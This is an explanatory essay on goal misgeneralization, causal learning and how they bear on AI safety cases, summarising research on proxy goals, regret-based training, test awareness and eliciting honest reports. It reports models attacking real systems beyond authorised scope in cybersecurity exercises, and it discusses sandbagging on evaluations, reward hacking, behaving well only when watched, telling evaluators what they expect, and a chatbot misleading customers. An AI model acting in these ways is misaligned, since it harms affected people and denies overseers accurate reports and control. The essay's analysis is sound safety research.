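In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. If the recorded attempts all go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. A reward model trained on people's preferences between these attempts may therefore reward calm water, even though calm water doesn't cause success. An agent trained on that reward could then learn the wrong goal of keeping the water calm, which it can do by standing still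 anywhere.

To reduce such mistakes, Chen and colleagues choose which attempts a person should judge. Their method ranks recorded attempts from best to worst. At each step, the person places the attempt whose position in the ranking would give the reward model the most information. An attempt that stops in the wrong square is useful because it shows calm water without success.

The method was tested on six tasks, with five training runs each. In a task that required crossing a row of lava, the average score was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. The standard method's scores also varied far more, because in some runs its reward model learned the wrong feature and the agent failed. The gains were small on two tasks in which the colour of an object or the position of a door misled the reward model (10.6 to 11.5, and 1.58 to 1.67). With so few runs, the statistical evidence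 is modest, but the results fit the idea that better evidence about the causes of reward leads to fewer wrong goals.

The same applies to reward models that favour long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents a reward model that separates the features that should affect the reward from those that merely accompany them. It gave nearly the same average score to mathematical answers of different lengths. This removes one known proxy, but a policy trained on the improved reward could still learn another, just as the CoinRun network learned a proxy from a perfectly accurate reward.

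### Choosing training levels by regret

The obvious remedy for CoinRun is to train on levels where the coin is not at the end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how best to use such levels when they are rare. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the intended goal.

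Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and the best possible policy earns 1 on every level. A policy that always goes to the end earns at least 0.99 on average. If training stops at any policy within a tolerance of 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce goal misgeneralization whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance.

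Their alternative is to minimise the policy's largest regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible policy on a level. An adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the policy trains on those. A policy that always goes to the end has a regret of up to 1 on distinguishing levels, so the adversary would keep choosing them. If the agent can see the whole level, a policy within 0.01 of the best solution to this problem has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level. It therefore can't do much worse than the best possible policy on any mixture of those levels, however common the distinguishing ones become.

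In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. The researchers tested this in three simple maze games. In two of them, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. This suggests that CoinRun's 2% is not a general rule. Training by regret usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels. When the most flexible adversary could calculate the best possible score exactly, it made training robust at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

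One version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. It estimated the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score there so far. Agents rarely scored well by chance on levels with many keys and few chests, so the estimates were unreliable and misled the adversary. An adversary that can only reuse existing levels also doesn't help if none of them are distinguishing. One that could edit levels, for instance by moving the cheese, prevented the wrong goal even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels.

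Moving the cheese is an intervention, and the adversary picks the interventions that expose the wrong goal. Training on these interventions gives a causal learner better evidence, but it also penalises an agent that already understands the game and pursues the proxy anyway. The remedy can therefore work without improving the agent's causal knowledge. However, developers must create the relevant situations and reward the right behaviour in them, which is much harder in medicine than in a maze.

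### Which goal does training select?

When several goals fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns may depend on which features it learns fastest and what it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Most trained first on one object and then on another. The researchers then offered each network a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs.

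The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each network, and the scores correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second, even for features that the second object didn't have.

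They explain these patterns with a model inspired by psychological theories of how animals learn associations. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and training adjusts the values of an object's features until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 8 and the network learns about shape three times as fast as colour:

- Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 6 and "red" a value of 2.
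- If the next goal is a black cross, that object is already worth 6. The missing 2 adds 1.5 to "cross" and 0.5 to "black".
- "Black" would have reached 2 if the network had trained only on black crosses.

So once the network prefers crosses, it learns to prefer black more slowly. It would even prefer a red cross, which now has a value of 9.5, to the black cross it trained on last, which has a value of 8.

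Even when Brown and Young fitted the full model only to networks trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of networks trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order probably matters less than which objects the network trained on. They used one type of network and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each combination of objects. Still, they could predict much about these networks' goals without measuring any causal knowledge.

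Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give another reason why the starting point matters. They consider a model that mixes several fixed policies, using policy i with probability w_i. If r_i is the average reward of that policy and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, reinforcement learning changes the score that controls w_i at the rate

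w_i × (r_i − r̄)

Suppose "get the coin" and "reach the end" both earn the maximum reward in training, and a third policy earns less. The two successful policies have the same value of r_i − r̄, so the probability of whichever started out more likely grows faster. Its lead over the other keeps increasing, but more and more slowly as the third policy's probability approaches zero.

They also built a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The model still had the knowledge it needed, since it could still answer the questions when they were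 labelled A. Barzdukas and colleagues built in this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows how training can select between policies but not how often such policies arise naturally.

Prior knowledge could still help by changing the starting probabilities. A language model that has read about many games in which players collect coins might start with a stronger tendency to go for the coin, which training would then reinforce. Broad knowledge could plausibly reduce goal misgeneralization this way, but nobody has shown that this would depend on causal reasoning.

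### An experiment to test the link

No published study appears to relate models' causal reasoning scores to how often they learn the wrong goal. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) comes fairly close. It shows that models will endorse faulty causal conclusions if a user presses them to, but it measures their responses to pressure, not the goals they learn in training.

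The simplest study would be to give many models a causal reasoning test, train them all with the same ambiguous reward, and see which ones adopt the proxy. The result would be hard to interpret because model size could be a confounder. Li and colleagues found that scores on METER, their test of causal reasoning about written passages, generally rise with model size, and larger models may also resist proxies for unrelated reasons.

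A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could make many copies of one model and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group would train on the results of interventions in invented games, the second on the same amount of text about those games without any interventions, and the third on the second group's text plus a plain statement of what earns points in a new game. All the copies would then train on that new game, in which a proxy always coincides with the intended goal.

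The test would use situations where pursuing the proxy no longer achieves the intended goal. A copy would count as misgeneralizing only if it competently pursued the proxy and could also achieve the intended goal when told to. The researchers would separately test what each copy knew about how the game works and about what earns points. If the copies that studied interventions adopted the proxy less often than those that read ordinary text, causal learning would protect against wrong goals. If only the plain statement helped, general tests of causal reasoning would predict wrong goals poorly, and developers would do better to test what a model knows about its reward.

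The experiment would need many training runs, because copies of the same model can learn different goals by chance. Each group would need about 42 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong goals from 60% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs is feasible with small models.

The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the proxy and the goal separated in a small share of the training levels, say 1%, 3% and 10%. If the two never separate, a causal learner can rely only on what it already knows, but if they sometimes do, it should need fewer examples than other learners to discover what earns the reward. If causal learning matters for goals, the copies that studied interventions should learn the intended goal at a lower percentage than the copies that read ordinary text.

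## What a causal limit would imply for safety arguments

An AI system that can't work out what its actions would cause may be unable to carry out a harmful plan, which could make it safer. But the same limit could also make it more dangerous, because a system that has learned the wrong cues may behave well in tests and badly in real use.

Whether models learn causal structure matters for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Weak causal knowledge counts as a protection in an incapacity argument and as a hazard in a fragility argument. A legibility argument instead assumes that capable systems have good causal models, and concludes that people can use these models to oversee the systems.

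### Incapacity: too little causal knowledge to do serious harm

The incapacity argument has three premises:

- To do serious harm, a system must plan for situations it has not met before, which takes a good causal model.
- The system's poor results on causal tests show that it has no such model.
- It can't make up for this with tools or experiments, and the limit will last as long as people use the system.

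*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning an indirect inability argument. Such an argument shows that a model lacks a skill the dangerous task supposedly requires, whereas a direct one shows that the model fails at the task itself, even with every incentive to succeed. Google DeepMind made an indirect argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not about causal reasoning. It claimed that a model could do severe harm by covertly pursuing the wrong goals only if it had situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

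Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reply that severe harm can take much less. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither case involved stealth, or even a plan. The errors did so much damage because they reached important systems and ordinary checks failed to stop them. (Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves use as a threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example.)

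A defender could answer that these were accidents, whereas the argument concerns deliberate plans. A system that tried to escape human control would have to predict how people trying to stop it would respond to moves nobody had made before, and past correlations are a poor guide to that. This reply seems right, but it narrows the conclusion to deliberate plans. A system with access to a power grid could still cause a blackout by misunderstanding the grid, and poor causal knowledge makes such accidents more likely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites that had minimal real-world impact, so acting outside instructions is not in itself evidence of an ability to do serious harm.

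A deliberate plan might also need good causal knowledge of only one field, such as software, where models can learn from their own experiments. A low average score across greenhouses, factories and hospitals wouldn't rule out a skilled attack on a computer network.

Poor test results are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Barrett and colleagues judge that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Causal tests have the same problem. In ACED, for example, some models repaired more systems once they could see the full conversation, so their original scores partly reflected a memory limit.

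A model might also do badly on causal tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides its skill because of what a high score would lead to is already reasoning about the effects of its actions, so the incapacity argument would fail for that model anyway. This only partly answers the worry, because the reasoning involved is simple and evaluators who see only the low score would still draw the wrong conclusion.

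An agent can make up for a good deal of missing causal knowledge by running experiments. In ACED, a simple testing procedure with no causal graph repaired about half the broken systems. Harmful plans are hard to practise when experiments are slow and visible. For example, a failed attempt to deceive a company's staff puts them on guard, so an agent can't repeat it under the same conditions. But an agent with a private copy of a program can attack it as often as it likes. The protection a causal limit gives therefore depends on what the agent can access.

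Any such limit may not last long. A model that can find out why a data centre is failing is worth a lot of money, so developers are trying to build one. Barrett and colleagues raise the same concern about DeepMind's safety case, which relies on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are working to add. They recommend that a safety case explain what observations would make it invalid. If a safety case relied on a causal limit, developers would at least have to repeat the tests for each new model and whenever a model got better tools or a longer memory. ACED's repair scores differed so much between models that a limit found in one is little evidence of the same limit in another.

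The inability argument works better as a supplement to other protections. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's case to rely mainly on control measures and other safeguards. It finds that many of the objections would defeat an inability argument alone but matter less in the new version, and it reports a strong case for dropping the inability branch.

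Stronger causal learning undermines the incapacity argument. It would also prevent some accidents, but that benefit belongs to a different part of a safety case.

### Fragility: good conduct that rests on the wrong cues

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to check with a person before it deletes valuable data. In training, every valuable database has "prod" in its name, so the agent learns to check when it sees "prod". It passes all the company's tests because they use the same naming scheme. If a customer whose main database is called "test2" then asks the agent to free up some space, the agent may delete the database without checking.

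The general argument has two premises:

- A system's good conduct rests partly on features that only accompany the situations it met in training.
- Tests share these features with training, but real use sometimes doesn't.

If both are true, good test results don't show how the system will behave under new conditions.

Varied training data may give large models little reason to rely on any single cue, but it can't remove a cue that stays the same throughout training, such as the fact that the model is being trained. A model that has read thousands of accounts of lost data probably knows that a database's name doesn't determine its value. But if artificial-looking situations never have real consequences during training, a model may learn to behave differently in them.

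Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could recognise tests better than chance, though the best scored only 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When harmful requests were hypothetical, firm refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. The framing of a request had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons and raised compliance by up to 30 points. Chance alone would produce about 7 such results at the usual 5% threshold, so framing seems to matter, but most comparisons showed no clear effect.

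Nayan and colleagues conclude that tests overstate how safe models are in use, but their result on hypothetical requests doesn't clearly support this. A model that refuses less when a request looks artificial could seem less safe in an artificial test than it is in use. The finding shows that behavior depends on cues, but the resulting error could either overstate or understate safety.

In a more serious case, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents in September 2026. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Attacks in such exercises are normally harmless because the targets are simulated. The mistake meant that attacks could reach real systems, and several of the models went on treating those systems as part of the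 exercise.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that this behaviour involved more than reliance on a cue that had stopped being reliable. Researchers intervened on the evidence in front of Claude Mythos 5 by editing the record of the most worrying incident and rerunning the model from that point. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief in a simulation was therefore probably not the main cause of its behaviour. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers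 added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. This supports the fragility argument's conclusion that test results may not carry over, even though a spurious cue explains only part of what happened. Better causal knowledge might not have helped, because a model can have good evidence about the effects of its actions and still give it too little weight.

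Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results don't show how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

Developers can reduce the gap between tests and real use by drawing their tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they counted again in its actual conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method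 correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where they could compare the method with tests built from deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

These results are evidence against a strong version of the fragility argument, in which we can learn almost nothing about real use from tests. They are weaker as forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one kind of reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend), and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as imperfect imitation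 of the tools a model uses, so a modest difference in conditions could produce an error of this size.

These forecasts also cover only single replies in ChatGPT conversations, and the test conversations closely resembled the later ones. They therefore show that results carry over between similar conditions, while the fragility argument is mainly about conditions that differ from anything in the tests.

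Researchers could test how fragile current models are by separately varying whether an action would do harm and whether the situation looks like a test. They could give the coding agent valuable and worthless databases, each in a realistic company and in an obvious exercise. If its behavior changed with the setting while the value of the data stayed the same, it would be relying on a correlate. If its behavior depended only on the value of the data, even in settings and under names that weren't in its training, its test results would deserve more trust. The hard part is making the harmless cases look real. Recorded conversations help, since models in OpenAI's simulations treated the situation as a possible test about as rarely as they did in real use.

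Stronger causal learning could improve or reduce safety. An agent that understands why losing the only copy of a customer's records does damage can apply that knowledge to a database with any name. But an agent with a better causal model may also work out that developers read its test results and retrain or withdraw models that do badly. It could then behave well only when it expects somebody to check, which would make its test results even less informative than those of the agent that looks for "prod".

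### Legibility: predicting an agent from its behaviour

A more hopeful argument also has three premises:

- A capable agent must contain a causal model of its environment.
- Overseers can extract that model by watching the agent, questioning it or examining its internals.
- With the model in hand, they can predict what the agent will do and check its plans.

Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the claim that capable agents contain causal models, but no current system is robust enough to meet the theorem's conditions. The most dangerous systems would plausibly be those closest to meeting them, so most of the difficulty lies in extracting and using their causal models.

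In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can learn about an agent by watching it. They represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model that accounts for its behaviour, without claiming that the agent literally contains one. They also assume that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in training and chooses whatever it expects to work best.

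In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients have one of two levels of blood pressure, Z = 0 or Z = 1. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table lists five equally common kinds of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly, and shows whether each kind recovers under each treatment. Models A and B are causal models the AI might have learned.

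| Patient | Usual Z | In training (0 / 1) | Z fixed at 1, model A (0 / 1) | Z fixed at 1, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Second kind | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| Third kind | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Fourth kind | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Fifth kind | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

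In training, the AI prefers treatment 1 whichever model it has learned, so watching it there cannot reveal which one it has. Once patients take the second drug, it will keep using treatment 1 if it has learned model A but switch to treatment 0 if it has learned model B. The models disagree about all patients except those whose Z is normally 1, because the AI saw in training what happens to those patients.

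Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If the treatment doesn't affect Z and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, their condition for ruling out treatment 0 simplifies to

P(Z = 1) × (1 + p₁ − p₀) > 1

Here P(Z = 1) is the share of training cases in which Z was already 1, and p₁ and p₀ are the recovery rates in those cases with treatments 1 and 0. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing treatment 0. If 90% of patients had Z = 1 and the recovery rates were 80% and 30%, the left side would be 1.35, and the AI would be certain to choose treatment 1.

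The gap between two recovery rates can't exceed 1, so the condition can hold only if Z was already 1 in more than half of the training cases. An observer can therefore predict how the agent will respond when a variable is fixed at its usual value, but not when it is fixed at a rare value, and the rare values matter most for safety.

Other gaps in the observer's knowledge make prediction even harder. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. The AI may also pursue a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose the proxy counts patients as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where they really are. In the original example, the AI could judge treatment 1 to be at most 40 percentage points less effective than treatment 0. With the proxy, that gap could be as large as 64 points. If the observer doesn't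 know how the proxy relates to the real goal, they can learn nothing from the AI's behaviour in training.

These results don't contradict the theorem that robust agents reveal a causal model, because that theorem uses an agent's behaviour under every shift, while Bellot and colleagues' example uses its behaviour in one environment. Overseers can narrow the possibilities by watching the agent in more environments or by learning part of the true causal graph. They may also only need to rule out unsafe choices, rather than predict every choice. But the surest way to learn how the AI treats patients who take the second drug is to test it on such patients, and overseers wanted to predict its behaviour so that they could avoid that kind of test.

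### Legibility: asking an agent what it believes

Instead of inferring an agent's beliefs, overseers could train it to report them. Friedl and colleagues study this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train a capable system to answer honestly, even about things the people asking can't observe.

They define an answer as truthful if it is correct and as honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. The two can differ. A football referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy will sometimes honestly make a wrong call. Another referee, whose assistants are always right, may overrule a correct report because he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. He is also being honest, but his model of the situation is false.

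An agent's honest and truthful answers coincide under two conditions. Its observations must settle the question with certainty, and it must be capable enough that its causal model gives the true answer the highest probability. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent meets the second condition whenever it meets the first. Their proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing in the environment except its reward. That assumption usually fails when the agent is asked whether code is safe to run, because its answer affects whether the code is run.

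The best case for legibility is one where the agent's honest answers are always true, because developers can then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. But they can only reward answers they judge to be true.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that checks computer code. It labels each piece of code "correct" or "faulty" and earns a reward when a human engineer agrees. Suppose the agent can always tell whether code works. It could report what it believes or what it expects the engineer to believe. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each policy would earn the reward, using invented error rates for the engineer.

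| The engineer's judgements in training | Agent reports its own belief | Agent reports the engineer's expected belief |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 100 |
| Misses every timing bug, which 10% of the code contains | 90 | 100 |
| Mislabels a random 10% of the code | 90 | 90 |

Random mistakes by the engineer do little damage because the agent can't predict them. Its best guess at the engineer's verdict is therefore the true answer, so a policy of predicting the verdict gives the same answers as a policy of reporting the truth.

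Timing bugs are different because the agent can learn that the engineer always misses them. It then earns a reward for calling code with such a bug "correct", but not for calling it "faulty". Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, *every* agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it reports what the evaluator believes. Greater capability makes this worse, because an agent that never noticed that the engineer misses timing bugs would have no reason to lie about them.

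Training only on code that the engineer can judge perfectly doesn't solve this, because both policies earn full marks and the reward doesn't favour either. If somebody then submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest agent calls it "faulty" and the evaluation simulator calls it "correct". The engineer would agree with the simulator and might conclude that the honest agent had made a mistake.

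This is a special case of the result about ambiguous goals. The goals "report the truth" and "report what the evaluator believes" lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior afterwards. Friedl and colleagues conclude that even faultless feedback can't guarantee an honest agent if the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training.

Their theorem doesn't show how often training would produce an evaluation simulator. A real training method might favour honesty, for instance if a model already understands code well but would have to learn the engineer's habits from scratch. Or it might favour simulation, since language models learn from a vast amount of text about what people believe.

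Developers can also plant subtle flaws in code and reward the agent for finding them. They know where the flaws are, even though an engineer reading the code would miss them. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this separates two goals that used to coincide. However, it works only for flaws that people know how to create, and an agent might learn to recognise planted ones.

The theorem covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from its internals. The Othello-GPT experiments show that researchers can sometimes read and edit what a network represents, but those researchers knew the true board for every game. A probe for whether code is correct would also need labelled examples. If the labels come only from code that the engineer judges correctly, the probe may instead detect whether the engineer would approve the code, because the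 two agree on every example. Researchers would again need cases where the engineer misjudges the code and they know whether it is correct. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

Stronger causal learning therefore has opposite effects on legibility. It makes an agent's beliefs more accurate, and so more useful to anyone who can access them, but it also improves the agent's model of its evaluators, including what they fail to notice.

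### Intent, deception and harm

Some people judging an AI system's conduct ask whether it acted intentionally. On a common philosophical account, an agent intends a result if it acts in order to bring that result about. It deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something it believes is false. Friedl and colleagues note that belief underlies both concepts and that researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs.

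If these definitions are right, only an agent with some causal model can intend or deceive. Suppose a customer service chatbot tells customers their refunds are on the way when they aren't. If it has only learned that this sentence correlates with high ratings, it isn't deceiving anyone, because it has no model of how the sentence affects customers. It is deceiving them if it chooses the sentence because it predicts they will believe it and stop complaining. The customers go without their money in both cases, so proof that a system can't deceive in this sense would be little reassurance.

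The claim is wrong about harm itself. Under the definition Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms a person if they would have been better off without it. This depends on what happens in the world, so the chatbot harms the customer whether or not it has a causal model. An agent needs a causal model only to *believe* that it is doing harm.

That belief requires counterfactual knowledge, the highest of Pearl's three levels. In the medical example, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0. Given only those rates, the share of patients who recover only with treatment 0, and whom treatment 1 therefore harms, could be from 0 to 40%. In the table, these patients are the third kind and make up 20%. An AI that knew only the recovery rates could always choose the treatment with the higher rate without any definite belief about how many patients it harmed. Bellot and colleagues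 also prove that no one can tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether it considers its decisions fair, meaning that a person would have had the same result as a member of a different group.

If a system learned causal structure better, it would be more meaningful to ask what it intended, because its choices would depend on definite predictions about their effects. It would also be able to deceive deliberately, including about its intentions.
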